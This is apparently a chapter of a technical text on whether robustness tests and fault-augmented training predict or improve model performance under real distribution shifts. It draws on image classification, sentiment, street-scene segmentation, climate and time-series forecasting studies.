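A monitor can detect a shift even when no rule covers its cause. In the focus groups, one team expected its model to assign about 5% of cases to a certain class. If that share suddenly jumped to 20%, the team would know that something was wrong with either the population or the model. Six of the seven groups tracked predictions in some way.

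General checks like this also produce false alarms, so one team acts only when several signals change together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of predictions. The team gets fewer false alarms but could miss a fault that affects only one signal.

Suppose a large employer in the town closes and demand falls by 30 MW in every hour, a change that no test in the suite covered. If the forecast's daily average error normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 15 MW, and errors on different days are independent, the four-day average has a standard deviation of 7.5 MW. A persistent error of 30 MW is four times that, so the utility would notice it within days. The developers can then add a rule for the loss of a large customer, with a severity range based on the demand of the town's biggest users, and run it on the next version of the model.

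## Whether passing the tests predicts performance under real shifts

A utility's developers who run a test suite on ten candidate models will probably release one of the models with the best scores. That choice makes sense only if those models also do better next summer, or after a year of real thermometer drift. The developers can already predict performance from the error on held-out winter hours, which takes less work to measure. The suite is worth running if it predicts performance under the real shift better than that error does alone.

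A correlation between test scores and real performance can't alone show that a test improves prediction, because the models' ordinary errors may predict real performance just as well. Suppose three models have average errors of 20, 30 and 40 MW in winter, 30, 40 and 50 MW under simulated drift, and 60, 90 and 120 MW in summer. The drift test ranks the models correctly for summer, but the winter errors give the same ranking, so the test adds no information about their order.

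A *partial correlation* removes the part that ordinary performance explains. Let C be a model's performance on unshifted, or *clean*, data, T its score in the tests and S its performance under the real shift. If r(T, S) is the ordinary correlation between T and S across many models, then

r(T, S | C) = [r(T, S) − r(T, C) r(S, C)] / √[(1 − r(T, C)²)(1 − r(S, C)²)].

Better models tend to do better everywhere, so we should expect a high raw correlation between test scores and performance under real shifts even if the tests are uninformative. For example, if both have a correlation of 0.9 with accuracy on unshifted data, they can have a correlation of 0.81 with each other and a partial correlation of zero after controlling for that accuracy.

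### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem by giving each model a baseline. It studies classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the paper's example, model A has an accuracy of 80% on clean data and 75% under a shift, while model B has 90% and 76%. Model B is slightly more accurate under the shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points, compared with five for model A.

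To find out what loss is normal, the researchers plot the two accuracies for many models that nobody designed for robustness, and fit a line. They first convert each accuracy to its log-odds. On this scale an improvement from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%. The line gives the accuracy β(x) that a typical model with clean accuracy x reaches under the shift, and a model's *effective robustness* is the difference from that baseline:

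ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_clean(f)).

Suppose the shift lowers the log-odds of a typical model by 0.6. A model with 80% clean accuracy should then score 69% under the shift, and one with 90% should score 83%. Model A's effective robustness is about +6 points, and model B's is about −7.

Effective robustness is a poor way to choose a model for release, because a model can gain it by getting worse on clean data. The researchers therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy under the shift when developers apply a technique meant to make a model more robust. One of their tests counts a prediction as correct only if it is right for all similar neighbouring frames of a video. On this test, versions of the network ResNet-50 that resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points but were 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version. A developer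 should choose a model by its expected performance under the shift, and use effective robustness to check whether a test helps to predict that performance.

### Sentiment models that differ only in their random seed

Yang and colleagues avoided most of the problem by comparing models with nearly equal clean accuracy. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times to rate the sentiment of Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, changing only the random seed. The models had similar accuracy on those reviews, but their accuracy varied on reviews of ten other kinds of product, such as films and television.

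As tests, the researchers used keyword searches to select eight slices of the home and kitchen validation data, each meant to represent a capability. Two slices covered negation. The others covered words that reverse a statement ("refuse", "doubt"), phrases such as "would have", comparisons, mixed opinions ("but", "although"), weakening words ("kind of") and strengthening words ("very"). For each of the ten product domains they fitted the formula

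accuracy in new domain = a + b × (accuracy at home) + c₁ × (slice 1) + … + c₈ × (slice 8)

and compared it with a formula that used only the accuracy at home. In five of the ten domains, the slices improved the fit significantly. Randomly chosen subsets of reviews did not give a similar improvement, and neither did random numbers.

Eight extra predictors will always improve a fit somewhat. With 100 models and nine predictors that have nothing to do with the outcome, R², the share of variance that a formula explains, averages about 0.09 by chance. The researchers therefore used the adjusted version,

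R²_adj = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1),

where n is the number of models and p the number of predictors. This correction and the random subsets make it unlikely that the whole result is an artefact. Five domains are also far more than the one in twenty that a 5% significance threshold would flag by chance, although the same 100 models appear in all ten domains, so the ten results are not independent.

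Neither safeguard measures how well the formula would predict a 101st model. Errors in estimating nine coefficients reduce accuracy on new data more than errors in estimating one. Suppose in-distribution accuracy alone gives an adjusted R² of 0.20 and adding the slices raises it to 0.30. For newly trained models, the expected values would be about 0.18 and 0.22, so more than half of the gain would disappear. Fitting the formula on 80 models and predicting the other 20 would have measured this loss directly, but the paper describes no such check.

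The slices helped more in domains that were further from home and kitchen products. Distance here means how easily a classifier can tell the two sets of reviews apart. The researchers suggest that in a nearby domain, accuracy on home and kitchen reviews leaves little for other tests to explain. This finding doesn't conflict with "Severe but Harmless", the traffic study in which distance failed to predict loss, because it relates distance to how useful the tests are, not to the size of the loss.

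Some slices were more useful than others. The slice with words that reverse a statement improved the prediction in 20% of cases on its own, and adding the "would have" slice improved it further in 40%. The researchers also note that capabilities can conflict, so models that do better on one generalise worse. A developer who averages the eight scores, or counts how many tests a model passes, would lose this information.

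Because only the seeds differ, the experiment applies most directly to a developer who has trained one design several times and wants to pick the best version. It applies less to choosing between a neural network and a decision tree.

### Simulated corruptions and natural changes in photographs

Taori and colleagues asked whether simulated shifts predict natural ones across a much more varied collection of 204 ImageNet models. Their simulated shifts alter existing photographs with noise, blur, artificial weather, compression or adversarial attacks. Their natural shifts are collections of unaltered photographs:

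- ImageNetV2 is a new test set whose makers repeated the original ImageNet procedure.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes.
- Two collections contain single video frames, and two stricter versions also require correct predictions on neighbouring frames.
- ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

Among the 78 models without special training, clean accuracy explained practically all of the variance in performance on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet and one video collection, and 83% on the other video collection. Testing these models on a suite of simulated shifts could therefore add little to predictions of their performance under natural shifts.

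The researchers then took the remaining models, which had either a robustness measure or extra training data, and compared their effective robustness under simulated and natural shifts. The table gives some of the correlations. Both video columns use the ImageNet-Vid-Robust collection.

| Simulated shift | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video frames | Neighbouring frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
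| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Average of adversarial attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |

No simulated shift correlated highly with all the natural ones. The largest coefficient, 0.84, was between adversarial attacks and neighbouring video frames, which resemble each other in that both involve changes a person hardly notices. The same attacks had a slightly negative correlation with ObjectNet, which shows objects in unfamiliar scenes. The highest coefficient for each natural shift is also partly luck, because the researchers compared more than 40 simulated shifts.

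Three models with almost the same clean accuracy show how the two kinds of robustness can diverge:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 points |
| ResNet-50 with two methods of altering training images | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 points |
| ResNet-152 with training data from 11,000 classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | +2.1 points |

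The second model is nearly 17 points better than the first under corruptions, but less than one point better on ImageNetV2 after adjusting for clean accuracy. A developer who chose a model based on the corruption tests would have overlooked the third one.

Small details of a simulation can also affect how well a test predicts real performance. The researchers tested brightness with published image files and with their own software, which altered the images in memory. The correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.56 for the files and 0.34 for the software, and the correlation with ObjectNet was 0.48 for the files and 0.11 for the software. Saving an image as a JPEG compresses it, which can itself affect accuracy. Two teams whose rules both specify "brightness" could therefore end up with tests that are not equally predictive.

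The low coefficients for two of the natural datasets should be interpreted with some caution. On ImageNetV2, the effective robustness of the listed models ranges only from about −1.4 to +2.1 points, and random error in measuring such small differences weakens any correlation. If the true differences between models and the measurement error both have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, even a perfect predictor can't reach a correlation above 0.71. Even if measurement error explains the low coefficients, no test is of much use to a developer choosing among models that will perform almost identically.

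ImageNet-A has a different problem because it consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while above that level each extra percentage point of accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set comes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. The dataset is hard mainly for models that resemble ResNet-50. A test suite can have the same problem if developers fill it with cases that their last model got wrong.

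### Choosing a better set of corruptions

An average over many corruptions could predict poorly because the selection is poor. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, examined this with 40 candidate corruptions. They first measured how much each pair overlaps, by training one model on each corruption and checking if the training helps with the other. Let R(m, c) be model m's accuracy on images with corruption c, divided by its accuracy on clean images. Model m₁ trained on corruption c₁, m₂ on c₂, and m₀ on neither. The overlap is

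O = ½ [ (R(m₁, c₂) − R(m₀, c₂)) / (R(m₂, c₂) − R(m₀, c₂)) + (R(m₂, c₁) − R(m₀, c₁)) / (R(m₁, c₁) − R(m₀, c₁)) ],

or zero if this is negative. Suppose a model without special training keeps 40% of its accuracy on noisy images, one trained on noise keeps 80%, and one trained on blur keeps 60%. Training on blur then provides half of the gain that training on noise does. If training on noise provides 30% of the possible gain on blurred images, the overlap is 0.4.

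Grouping corruptions with similar patterns of overlap produced six categories. Five roughly correspond to changes of position and shape, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. The researchers then measured how much accuracy 21 other models lost under each corruption. The losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions were in the same category and 0.10 if they were in different ones.

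They next built thousands of random suites and compared each model's average loss on a suite with its loss on five natural datasets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two collections of drawings and other artistic versions of the objects. The table shows correlations averaged over the five datasets.

| Suite | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| 6 corruptions from 2 categories | 0.668 |
| 6 corruptions from 3 categories | 0.694 |
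| 6 corruptions from 6 categories | 0.716 |
| 12 corruptions from 4 categories | 0.720 |
| 12 corruptions from 6 categories | 0.740 |
| 18 corruptions from 6 categories | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C, an existing suite of 15 corruptions | 0.702 |

The balance between categories also mattered. When the researchers replaced corruptions so that some categories had many more members than others, the correlation for suites of 12 fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. An average over the utility's suite has the same weakness if the suite has several thermometer rules but only one summer rule.

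The researchers describe some selections as much more predictive than others. The trend is consistent, but the gain is moderate. Based on the squared correlations, the worst type of suite explains roughly 45% of the variance and the best explains 56%. On ImageNetV2, the existing suite did better than the new ones (0.857 against 0.785), and the researchers don't know why. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.87, although the differences between suites are more certain than that interval implies because all the suites used the same models.

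Laugros and colleagues measured robustness as the drop in accuracy from clean to shifted data. They note that such drops are comparable only between models with similar clean accuracy, and state that their models meet this condition. But their 21 models range from small networks to a very large one trained on a huge collection of web images, and models of the same kinds in Taori and colleagues' list have clean accuracies from 62% to 84%. The drop itself also depends on clean accuracy. In the log-odds example, a typical model loses 11 points if its clean accuracy is 80% and 7 points if it is 90%. More accurate models therefore tend to have smaller drops in both simulated and natural tests.

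Three natural datasets appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. The first column of figures gives the correlations for ImageNet-C. The second gives the correlations for the average of all corruptions in the other study, which include those in ImageNet-C.

| Natural dataset | Accuracy drop (Laugros and colleagues) | Effective robustness (Taori and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
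| ObjectNet | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.64 | 0.02 |

The studies use different models, so clean accuracy may not explain the whole gap. But the coefficient is much lower for every dataset once the baseline accounts for clean accuracy, as one would expect if models that do better on clean data also do better on shifted data.

### Simulated and real weather

The most favourable result for simulated shifts comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested models that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or car. The models had learned from Cityscapes, which contains photographs from cities in and around Germany in typical weather. The researchers compared the models' scores on other Cityscapes photographs, altered with 15 corruptions of medium severity, with their scores on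 ACDC, which contains real street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night. The score is the *mean intersection over union*, which is the area where the prediction and the correct answer agree, divided by the area that either of them covers, calculated for each class and then averaged over the classes.

| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
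| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The corruptions include no artificial rain, so real rain contributes only to the overall figure. The study lists about 26 combinations of network designs for Cityscapes. With that many models, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and −0.04 to 0.65 for fog.

Simulations that looked more realistic did not reliably work better. Simulated snow looks different from real snow to a person, but it had the highest correlation. Simulated frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice laid over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The low figure for night is less surprising because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

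Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to collect real photographs of shifted conditions, but their own coefficients for fog and night don't fully support this. The study also compares raw scores without controlling for clean accuracy. If clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with both the simulated and the real results, that alone could produce the overall correlation of 0.76 between them. The partial correlation after controlling for clean accuracy would be 0.33 if those two correlations were 0.8, and 0.53 if they were 0.7.

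A larger benchmark from the same research group, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), suggests that this concern is justified. It reports that, among models trained on another dataset, ADE20K, those with higher clean scores also did better under corruptions. The strength of this relationship is unclear, because the text describes it as "some correlation" and the summary table as a strong one. The benchmark also finds that transformer-based models withstand corruptions better than convolutional networks. If the same is true in real fog and snow, part of the 0.76 reflects the difference between these two types of model. The tests would then be less useful for choosing between two transformers than the coefficient implies.

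However, if a moderate increase in brightness hardly affects these models, their brightness scores are close to their clean scores. The correlation of 0.270 would then mean that clean scores predict performance at night poorly, and a better simulation of darkness could predict it more accurately. Publishing the partial correlations for each condition would settle the question, and the researchers already have the scores needed to calculate them.

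Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real scores would not be enough to support a rule that sets a maximum loss. Suppose every model loses 5 points in simulated fog and 25 points in real fog. The simulation ranks the models perfectly, but a rule that allows a loss of 10 points would pass all of them. To use the simulated score as a pass mark, developers need some data from real fog to find out how the two losses are related.

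### Predicting a 40-year shift from the seasons

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used a recorded shift as the test instead of a simulated one. They wanted to know how well machine learning models of the atmosphere will perform in a future climate, for which no observations exist. Climate scientists have long used present-day seasons to narrow projections. For example, they use the seasonal cycle of temperature to estimate how much the planet will eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. The researchers applied the same reasoning to the errors of neural networks.

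The networks predicted monthly precipitation at each point of a global grid from three inputs: the air temperature near the surface, the height of a pressure level in the atmosphere, and the total water vapour above the point. A random search produced 200 designs that differed in their structure and training settings. The researchers trained each design twice in each region:

1. For the seasonal test, they trained it on the cooler season of all years and measured its error in the warmer season.
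2. For the climate test, they trained it on all months from 1979 to 1988 and measured its error in all months from 2019 to 2025.

The study excluded designs that had failed to train properly, meaning those with a training error in the worst tenth in either test. In three of four regions, designs with lower errors in the unseen season also had significantly lower errors four decades later.

The prediction became unreliable where the climate shift was weak compared with the seasonal one. If the later decades affect all designs about equally, there is no real ranking to predict, and the correlation mostly reflects noise. Developers can check for this in advance with the ratio that separates a season's difficulty from the effect of the shift. A ratio close to 1 means the shift causes little loss.

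Like the weather study, this study compares raw errors, which is a weakness. The designs came from a random search, so some probably predict rainfall better in any period. Leaving out the failed designs reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. The method also assumes that the laws linking the inputs to precipitation stay the same across seasons and decades. That is reasonable for atmospheric physics, but not for a town's response to heat, which changes as residents buy air conditioners.

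The researchers trained each design separately for the two tests, so the result supports choosing a design by its seasonal error. It doesn't show that a single trained model's seasonal error predicts its later performance.

### When the prediction has held

The experiments suggest that a test best predicts real performance when its changes to the data affect the model in the same way as the real shift. Performance under adversarial attacks predicted how consistent models were across neighbouring frames, and in the climate study, performance under one recorded shift predicted performance under another. Average performance over many unrelated corruptions was a much worse predictor of results on ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 once the researchers controlled for accuracy on clean data.

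This problem is less serious for shift rules, because they usually simulate the same change that developers expect. Most of the image studies instead ask whether one kind of change predicts performance under a different kind, such as whether noise and blur predict performance on new photographs. Adding two degrees to a thermometer reading is almost exactly what a thermometer that reads two degrees high does, so the test measures the relevant loss directly. Simulated fog is a much rougher copy of real fog, and its correlation of 0.349 shows that a simulation named after a real change doesn't necessarily predict performance under that change well. The more complicated the real change is, the more developers need evidence that their simulation reproduces its effect.

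The tests also help developers choose a model only if the real shift affects the candidates differently. If summer raises the error of all ten of the utility's models by about the same amount, the developers can pick the one with the lowest winter error. The tests add most when clean performance doesn't settle which model will do best under the shift, as with the 100 sentiment models in product domains very different from home and kitchen.

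None of these studies used recorded sensor faults, and the makers of SensorFault-Bench themselves call for validation against such records. The utility could carry out a comparison on a small scale. Suppose it has kept an old, uncalibrated thermometer next to a new one for a year. The developers could train a range of models on accurate readings, measure their errors with simulated drift and with the old thermometer's readings, and fit

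real error = a + b × (clean error) + c × (simulated error).

If c is clearly above zero on models that the developers left out of the fit, the simulation provides information that the clean error does not. Developers would need about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, and about 86 for the same chance of detecting one of 0.3. Small forecasting models take little enough compute that developers can train this many.

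## Whether training on the specified shifts makes models more robust

A shift rule can produce training data as well as tests. A utility's developers can add simulated drift to their winter records, train a model on the result, and hope that its forecasts suffer less when the real thermometer ages. Such training could help to different degrees:

- **On the same rule.** After training on offsets of up to 3 °C, the model makes smaller errors on new hours with such offsets.
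- **On related rules.** It also makes smaller errors under faults that it never met in training, such as a stuck or noisy thermometer.
- **In domains that no rule describes.** It also does better after a change that nobody simulated, such as the closure of a large employer.

### Why a rule stops being a test once a model has trained on it

Suppose a model fails 30% of the drift cases, and after training on such cases it fails only 5% of new ones. The lower failure rate doesn't show what the model learned. It may have learned to rely more on other inputs, such as wind speed and the hour of the day, which would help with any fault in the thermometer. Or it may have learned to subtract the difference between the average reading and the normal one for the date. That corrects a constant offset but not a stuck reading, and it would also wrongly lower the readings in an unusually warm week.

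Once a model has been trained on the drift cases, they show only how well it learned that particular fault, and no longer how it handles a fault it wasn't trained on. To find out whether the benefit extends to related rules, developers have to leave whole rules out of the training and test on those. To test on domains that no rule describes, they need records of a real change.

### How training on drift changes a forecast

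*Fault augmentation* means training a model on data to which the developers have added simulated faults, while the correct answers stay the same. A linear model shows the effect exactly. In the larger town, demand in the colder months is 1000 − 20T megawatts, and the model's mean squared error is 900 on accurate readings. Suppose temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 °C, and the developers add a random offset to each training record, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A least-squares fit then gives a slope of

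−20 × 5² / (5² + 2²) ≈ −17.2 MW per °C,

because part of the variation in the readings no longer has anything to do with demand.

| | Trained on accurate readings | Trained with random offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, accurate thermometer | 900 | 1090 |
| Mean squared error, thermometer 2 °C too high | 2500 | 2279 |
| Degradation ratio | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The degradation ratio improves considerably, but a developer who looked only at the ratio would overestimate the benefit, because the error under drift falls by only 9% and the error without drift rises by 21%. On a day that really is 10 °C colder than average, the new model's forecast is 28 MW too low. A model with a second thermometer or other useful inputs could do better because it could rely on those as well.

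### The design of SensorFault-Bench

SensorFault-Bench, the source of the fault formulas given earlier, reports the three quantities in that table separately. For each model, it measures the *clean error* on unaltered data and the average error under each of eight simulated faults, with severity drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The largest of the eight averages is the model's *worst-fault error*, and the degradation ratio is this error divided by the clean error. The worst fault can differ between models. Windmann and colleagues used four datasets of hourly readings and gave every model the last 96 hours.

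| Dataset | Inputs | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Air | 12 pollution and weather channels from one station | Fine-particle pollution, next 6 hours |
| Penmanshiel | 65 channels from one wind turbine | Power output, next 6 hours |
| ETTh1 | 7 channels from an electricity transformer | All 7 channels, next 96 hours |
| Traffic | 862 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area | All 862 sensors, next 96 hours |

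The researchers trained models on the first 60% of each dataset, validated them on the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%. For each combination of dataset, architecture and method, they tried up to 40 settings and kept the one with the lowest error on clean validation data. They used clean data for this choice because developers don't know before release which fault will occur.

Seven other faults are available only for training. Two are gradual drifts, one straight and one curved, two enlarge the readings by up to a factor of two, and two trim extreme readings. The seventh, packet loss, replaces short stretches with the most recent valid value. The researchers adapted the first six from a taxonomy in *From Faults to Features* by Brandt, Pütz and colleagues (2025), a study of pretraining models of vehicle dynamics to withstand sensor failures. Because the benchmark never scores models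 on faults they trained on, it tests whether training on some faults helps with related ones, but not how much it helps with the same ones. All the faults are simulated, so the benchmark doesn't directly test whether training helps with recorded faults.

### Seven forecasters without robustness training

The researchers first compared seven unmodified forecasters. SeasonalNaive repeats the last value or the last day. DLinear and GRU were also in the 2025 comparison of nine architectures. ModernTCN uses convolutions, TSMixer consists of plain neural layers, and PatchTST is a transformer that processes the history in short segments. Chronos-2, the pretrained model from the road traffic study, forecasts without training on the dataset. Each cell shows the clean error, the worst-fault error and, in brackets, the degradation ratio.

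| Model | Beijing Air | Penmanshiel | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeasonalNaive | 0.353 → 0.477 (1.35) | 0.389 → 0.514 (1.32) | 0.634 → 0.817 (1.29) | 1.270 → 1.537 (1.21) |
| DLinear | 0.329 → 0.536 (1.63) | 0.340 → 0.428 (1.26) | 0.438 → 0.548 (1.25) | 0.684 → 0.806 (1.18) |
| GRU | 0.281 → 0.352 (1.25) | 0.346 → 0.368 (1.06) | 0.664 → 0.707 (1.06) | 0.726 → 0.932 (1.28) |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 → 0.452 (1.50) | 0.336 → 0.397 (1.18) | 0.462 → 0.562 (1.22) | 0.575 → 0.728 (1.27) |
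| TSMixer | 0.359 → 0.414 (1.15) | 0.353 → 0.443 (1.26) | 0.475 → 0.555 (1.17) | 0.631 → 0.814 (1.29) |
| PatchTST | 0.338 → 0.465 (1.38) | 0.354 → 0.426 (1.20) | 0.431 → 0.566 (1.31) | 0.453 → 0.759 (1.68) |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349 → 0.429 (1.23) | 0.401 → 0.466 (1.16) | 0.496 → 0.718 (1.45) | 0.602 → 1.150 (1.91) |

On Traffic, PatchTST has by far the lowest clean error, but ModernTCN's error under its worst fault is lower than PatchTST's. SeasonalNaive has the second-lowest ratio on Traffic because its forecasts are so poor even without a fault. Repeating the training with two other random seeds did not change which model was best on each measure and dataset.

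Chronos-2 did badly on every dataset, in either its clean error or its degradation under faults. Its clean error is about the same as that of repeating the last value on Beijing Air, and higher on Penmanshiel. On ETTh1 and Traffic it has the largest degradation ratio of the seven models, and its worst fault on both is a stuck sensor. On Traffic, its ratio is 1.91 for stuck or missing readings, but at most 1.32 for timing faults and 1.12 for faults that change the values, such as noise. The researchers suggest that a model not trained on the dataset has to guess from context whether a flat line means a stuck sensor or a quiet process. They propose testing this by telling the model which readings are faulty.

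### What the robustness methods achieved

The researchers then applied seven methods to the five architectures they had trained themselves. The table shows the average change in the degradation ratio for each of three random seeds, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

| Method | Beijing Air | Penmanshiel | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault augmentation, using the seven training faults | −0.039, −0.218, +0.009 | −0.019, +0.043, −0.052 | −0.001, −0.003, −0.003 | −0.025, −0.009, −0.043 |
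| Adversarial training, on the most harmful small changes | −0.136, −0.341, −0.170 | −0.059, −0.033, −0.103 | 0.000, +0.002, −0.001 | +0.023, +0.023, +0.009 |
| Randomised training, on random changes | −0.146, −0.366, −0.169 | −0.036, −0.031, −0.058 | −0.004, +0.002, −0.003 | +0.011, +0.012, −0.002 |
| Randomised smoothing, which combines forecasts from randomly altered inputs | +0.001, −0.043, −0.009 | −0.002, +0.001, +0.006 | 0.000, +0.001, −0.001 | −0.021, −0.023, −0.017 |
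| Ensemble, which combines several models | +0.007, −0.422, +0.092 | −0.023, −0.022, −0.057 | −0.005, −0.002, −0.006 | −0.019, −0.018, −0.023 |
| Adaptive robust loss, which can give outliers less weight | −0.024, +0.357, −0.027 | +0.144, +0.124, +0.024 | +0.001, 0.000, −0.008 | −0.007, −0.005, −0.011 |
| RevIN, which standardises each window | +0.053, +0.099, +0.043 | +0.110, +0.144, +0.041 | +0.124, +0.131, +0.121 | +0.267, +0.291, +0.274 |

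No method helped everywhere. Adversarial and randomised training did best on Beijing Air and Penmanshiel, where noise was the worst fault for most models. Adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max L(f(x + d), y) ], with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i,

so the model learns from whichever small change d hurts it most. In a linear forecast Σ wᵢxᵢ, such a change can move the result by up to ε Σ|wᵢ|, while independent noise with standard deviation σ adds σ² Σwᵢ² to the mean squared error. Smaller weights reduce both, which may explain why this training protects against noise that it never used. DLinear's ratio on Beijing Air fell from 1.63 to 1.29 at the first seed, with almost no change in its clean error.

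On Traffic, missing data was the worst fault for most models, and a long gap is a large change. Adversarial training raised the ratio there at all three seeds. At two of them, the worst-fault error fell by 0.016, but the ratio still rose because the clean error fell more, by 0.020. A utility that cares about the size of its errors would have preferred the adversarially trained models in those two runs.

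The clearest warning comes from RevIN, which reduced the clean error at the first seed by 0.045 on ETTh1 and 0.063 on Traffic but raised both the ratio and the worst-fault error on every dataset at every seed. It standardises each window as Chronos-2 does, so if every reading from a sensor rises by b, the forecast for that sensor also rises by b. This is correct if traffic has really increased but wrong if the sensor has drifted, so a method can help with a process change and do harm under a measurement change. The researchers also consider the altered window statistics a likely cause, though their comparisons don't isolate it.

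### How far fault augmentation carried over

The seven training faults include short gaps but nothing like noise or spikes. This plausibly explains why fault augmentation lowered the ratio at every seed on Traffic, where gaps do the most damage, but lowered it at some seeds and raised it at others on Beijing Air and Penmanshiel.

The results are less consistent across individual architectures. At the first seed on Traffic, PatchTST's ratio fell by 0.174 while the other four architectures got worse by 0.012 on average, so the whole improvement in that run came from PatchTST. On Beijing Air, PatchTST makes the average result worse. Without it, the average changes are −0.033, −0.018 and −0.029, a small but consistent improvement.

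PatchTST varies so much because its robust and fragile versions can't be told apart by their error on clean validation data. At the second seed on Beijing Air, 14 settings had clean validation errors within 3% of the best. Ten of them had an average degradation ratio of 1.33. The other four, which combined a wide network with a high learning rate, averaged 2.39 and were most sensitive to spikes. The two groups had nearly equal average clean test errors, 0.336 and 0.340. The setting with the lowest clean validation error was the most fragile, with a ratio of 3.46.

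Developers could avoid such versions by including simulated faults in the validation data. When the researchers selected the improved models this way, fault augmentation's average reduction at the first seed grew from 0.039 to 0.090 on Beijing Air and from 0.025 to 0.065 on Traffic. But they selected the ordinary models used for comparison on clean data, so part of the gain may come from the selection rather than the training. Using the same faults for selection and scoring also makes the test less independent.

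Three seeds are few for effects this small. If fault augmentation had no effect, all three seeds would still show an improvement by chance one time in eight. On Penmanshiel, its effect varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so reliably detecting an average reduction of 0.02 would take nearly 50 seeds. The evidence on RevIN is much stronger, because all 12 results have the same sign.

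The worst fault also depends on what the model forecasts. When the models forecast only the oil temperature in ETTh1 instead of all seven channels, with the same sensors and faults, the worst fault changed from stuck or missing readings to noise or weakened signals for all seven architectures. Developers who choose training faults based on another team's results could easily prepare for the wrong fault.

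Fault severity matters less, but it can change the sign of small effects. Giving mild faults more weight reversed five of the 24 average effects of adversarial training, fault augmentation and RevIN, and all five were smaller than 0.03 after the reweighting.

Windmann and colleagues state that their benchmark applies one fault at a time, and that the same severity on the standardised scale can correspond to different physical errors for different sensors. They add that a low ratio is evidence of robustness only to the eight faults, and that the scores can't be used to certify a system as safe or to determine its operating limits.

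The benchmark provides moderate evidence that adversarial and randomised training transfer to related rules where noise is the main problem, and weak evidence that fault augmentation does.

### Language models trained on behavioural tests

Luz de Araujo and Roth, in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning* (2023), trained language models on CheckList's tests and measured how far the benefit extends. They used versions of BERT for three tasks: rating the sentiment of film reviews, detecting duplicate questions on Quora, and finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. CheckList's suites divide each task into *functionalities*, such as "a negated positive statement is negative", and group these into classes such as negation or fairness.

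The researchers tested the trained models in four ways. They used new cases of functionalities that the model had trained on, functionalities that they had left out one at a time, whole classes that they had left out, and left-out types of test, such as all invariance tests. Their score combines the average pass rate s_T with performance on the task's ordinary data, s_D:

G = 2 s_T s_D / (s_T + s_D).

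This harmonic mean is low if either part is low. A model that passes 95% of the tests but gets only 20% of ordinary cases right scores 33%.

They tried eight training techniques with three schedules, 24 variants in all. In every variant, the model scored highest on functionalities it had trained on. The table shows average scores on left-out material, in percent, and the largest gain of any variant over a model trained only on ordinary data, in percentage points.

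| Task | Functionality left out | Class left out | Test type left out | Largest gain, functionality | Largest gain, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 86.0 | 78.2 | 69.5 | +18.4 | +12.8 |
| Duplicate questions | 75.0 | 72.2 | 71.6 | +6.9 | +2.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 49.2 | 46.7 | 43.5 | +4.7 | +0.5 |

Training helped less when the left-out tests were less like the training cases. For sentiment, 20 of the 24 variants still improved significantly on left-out classes. For duplicate questions, only seven did, and for reading comprehension, none did.

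Some of the large gains for sentiment may come from learning the format of the tests rather than from transfer. The film reviews are all either positive or negative, while the test suite also has a neutral label and includes many tweets about airlines. A model can learn the extra label and the style of the tweets from almost any part of the suite.

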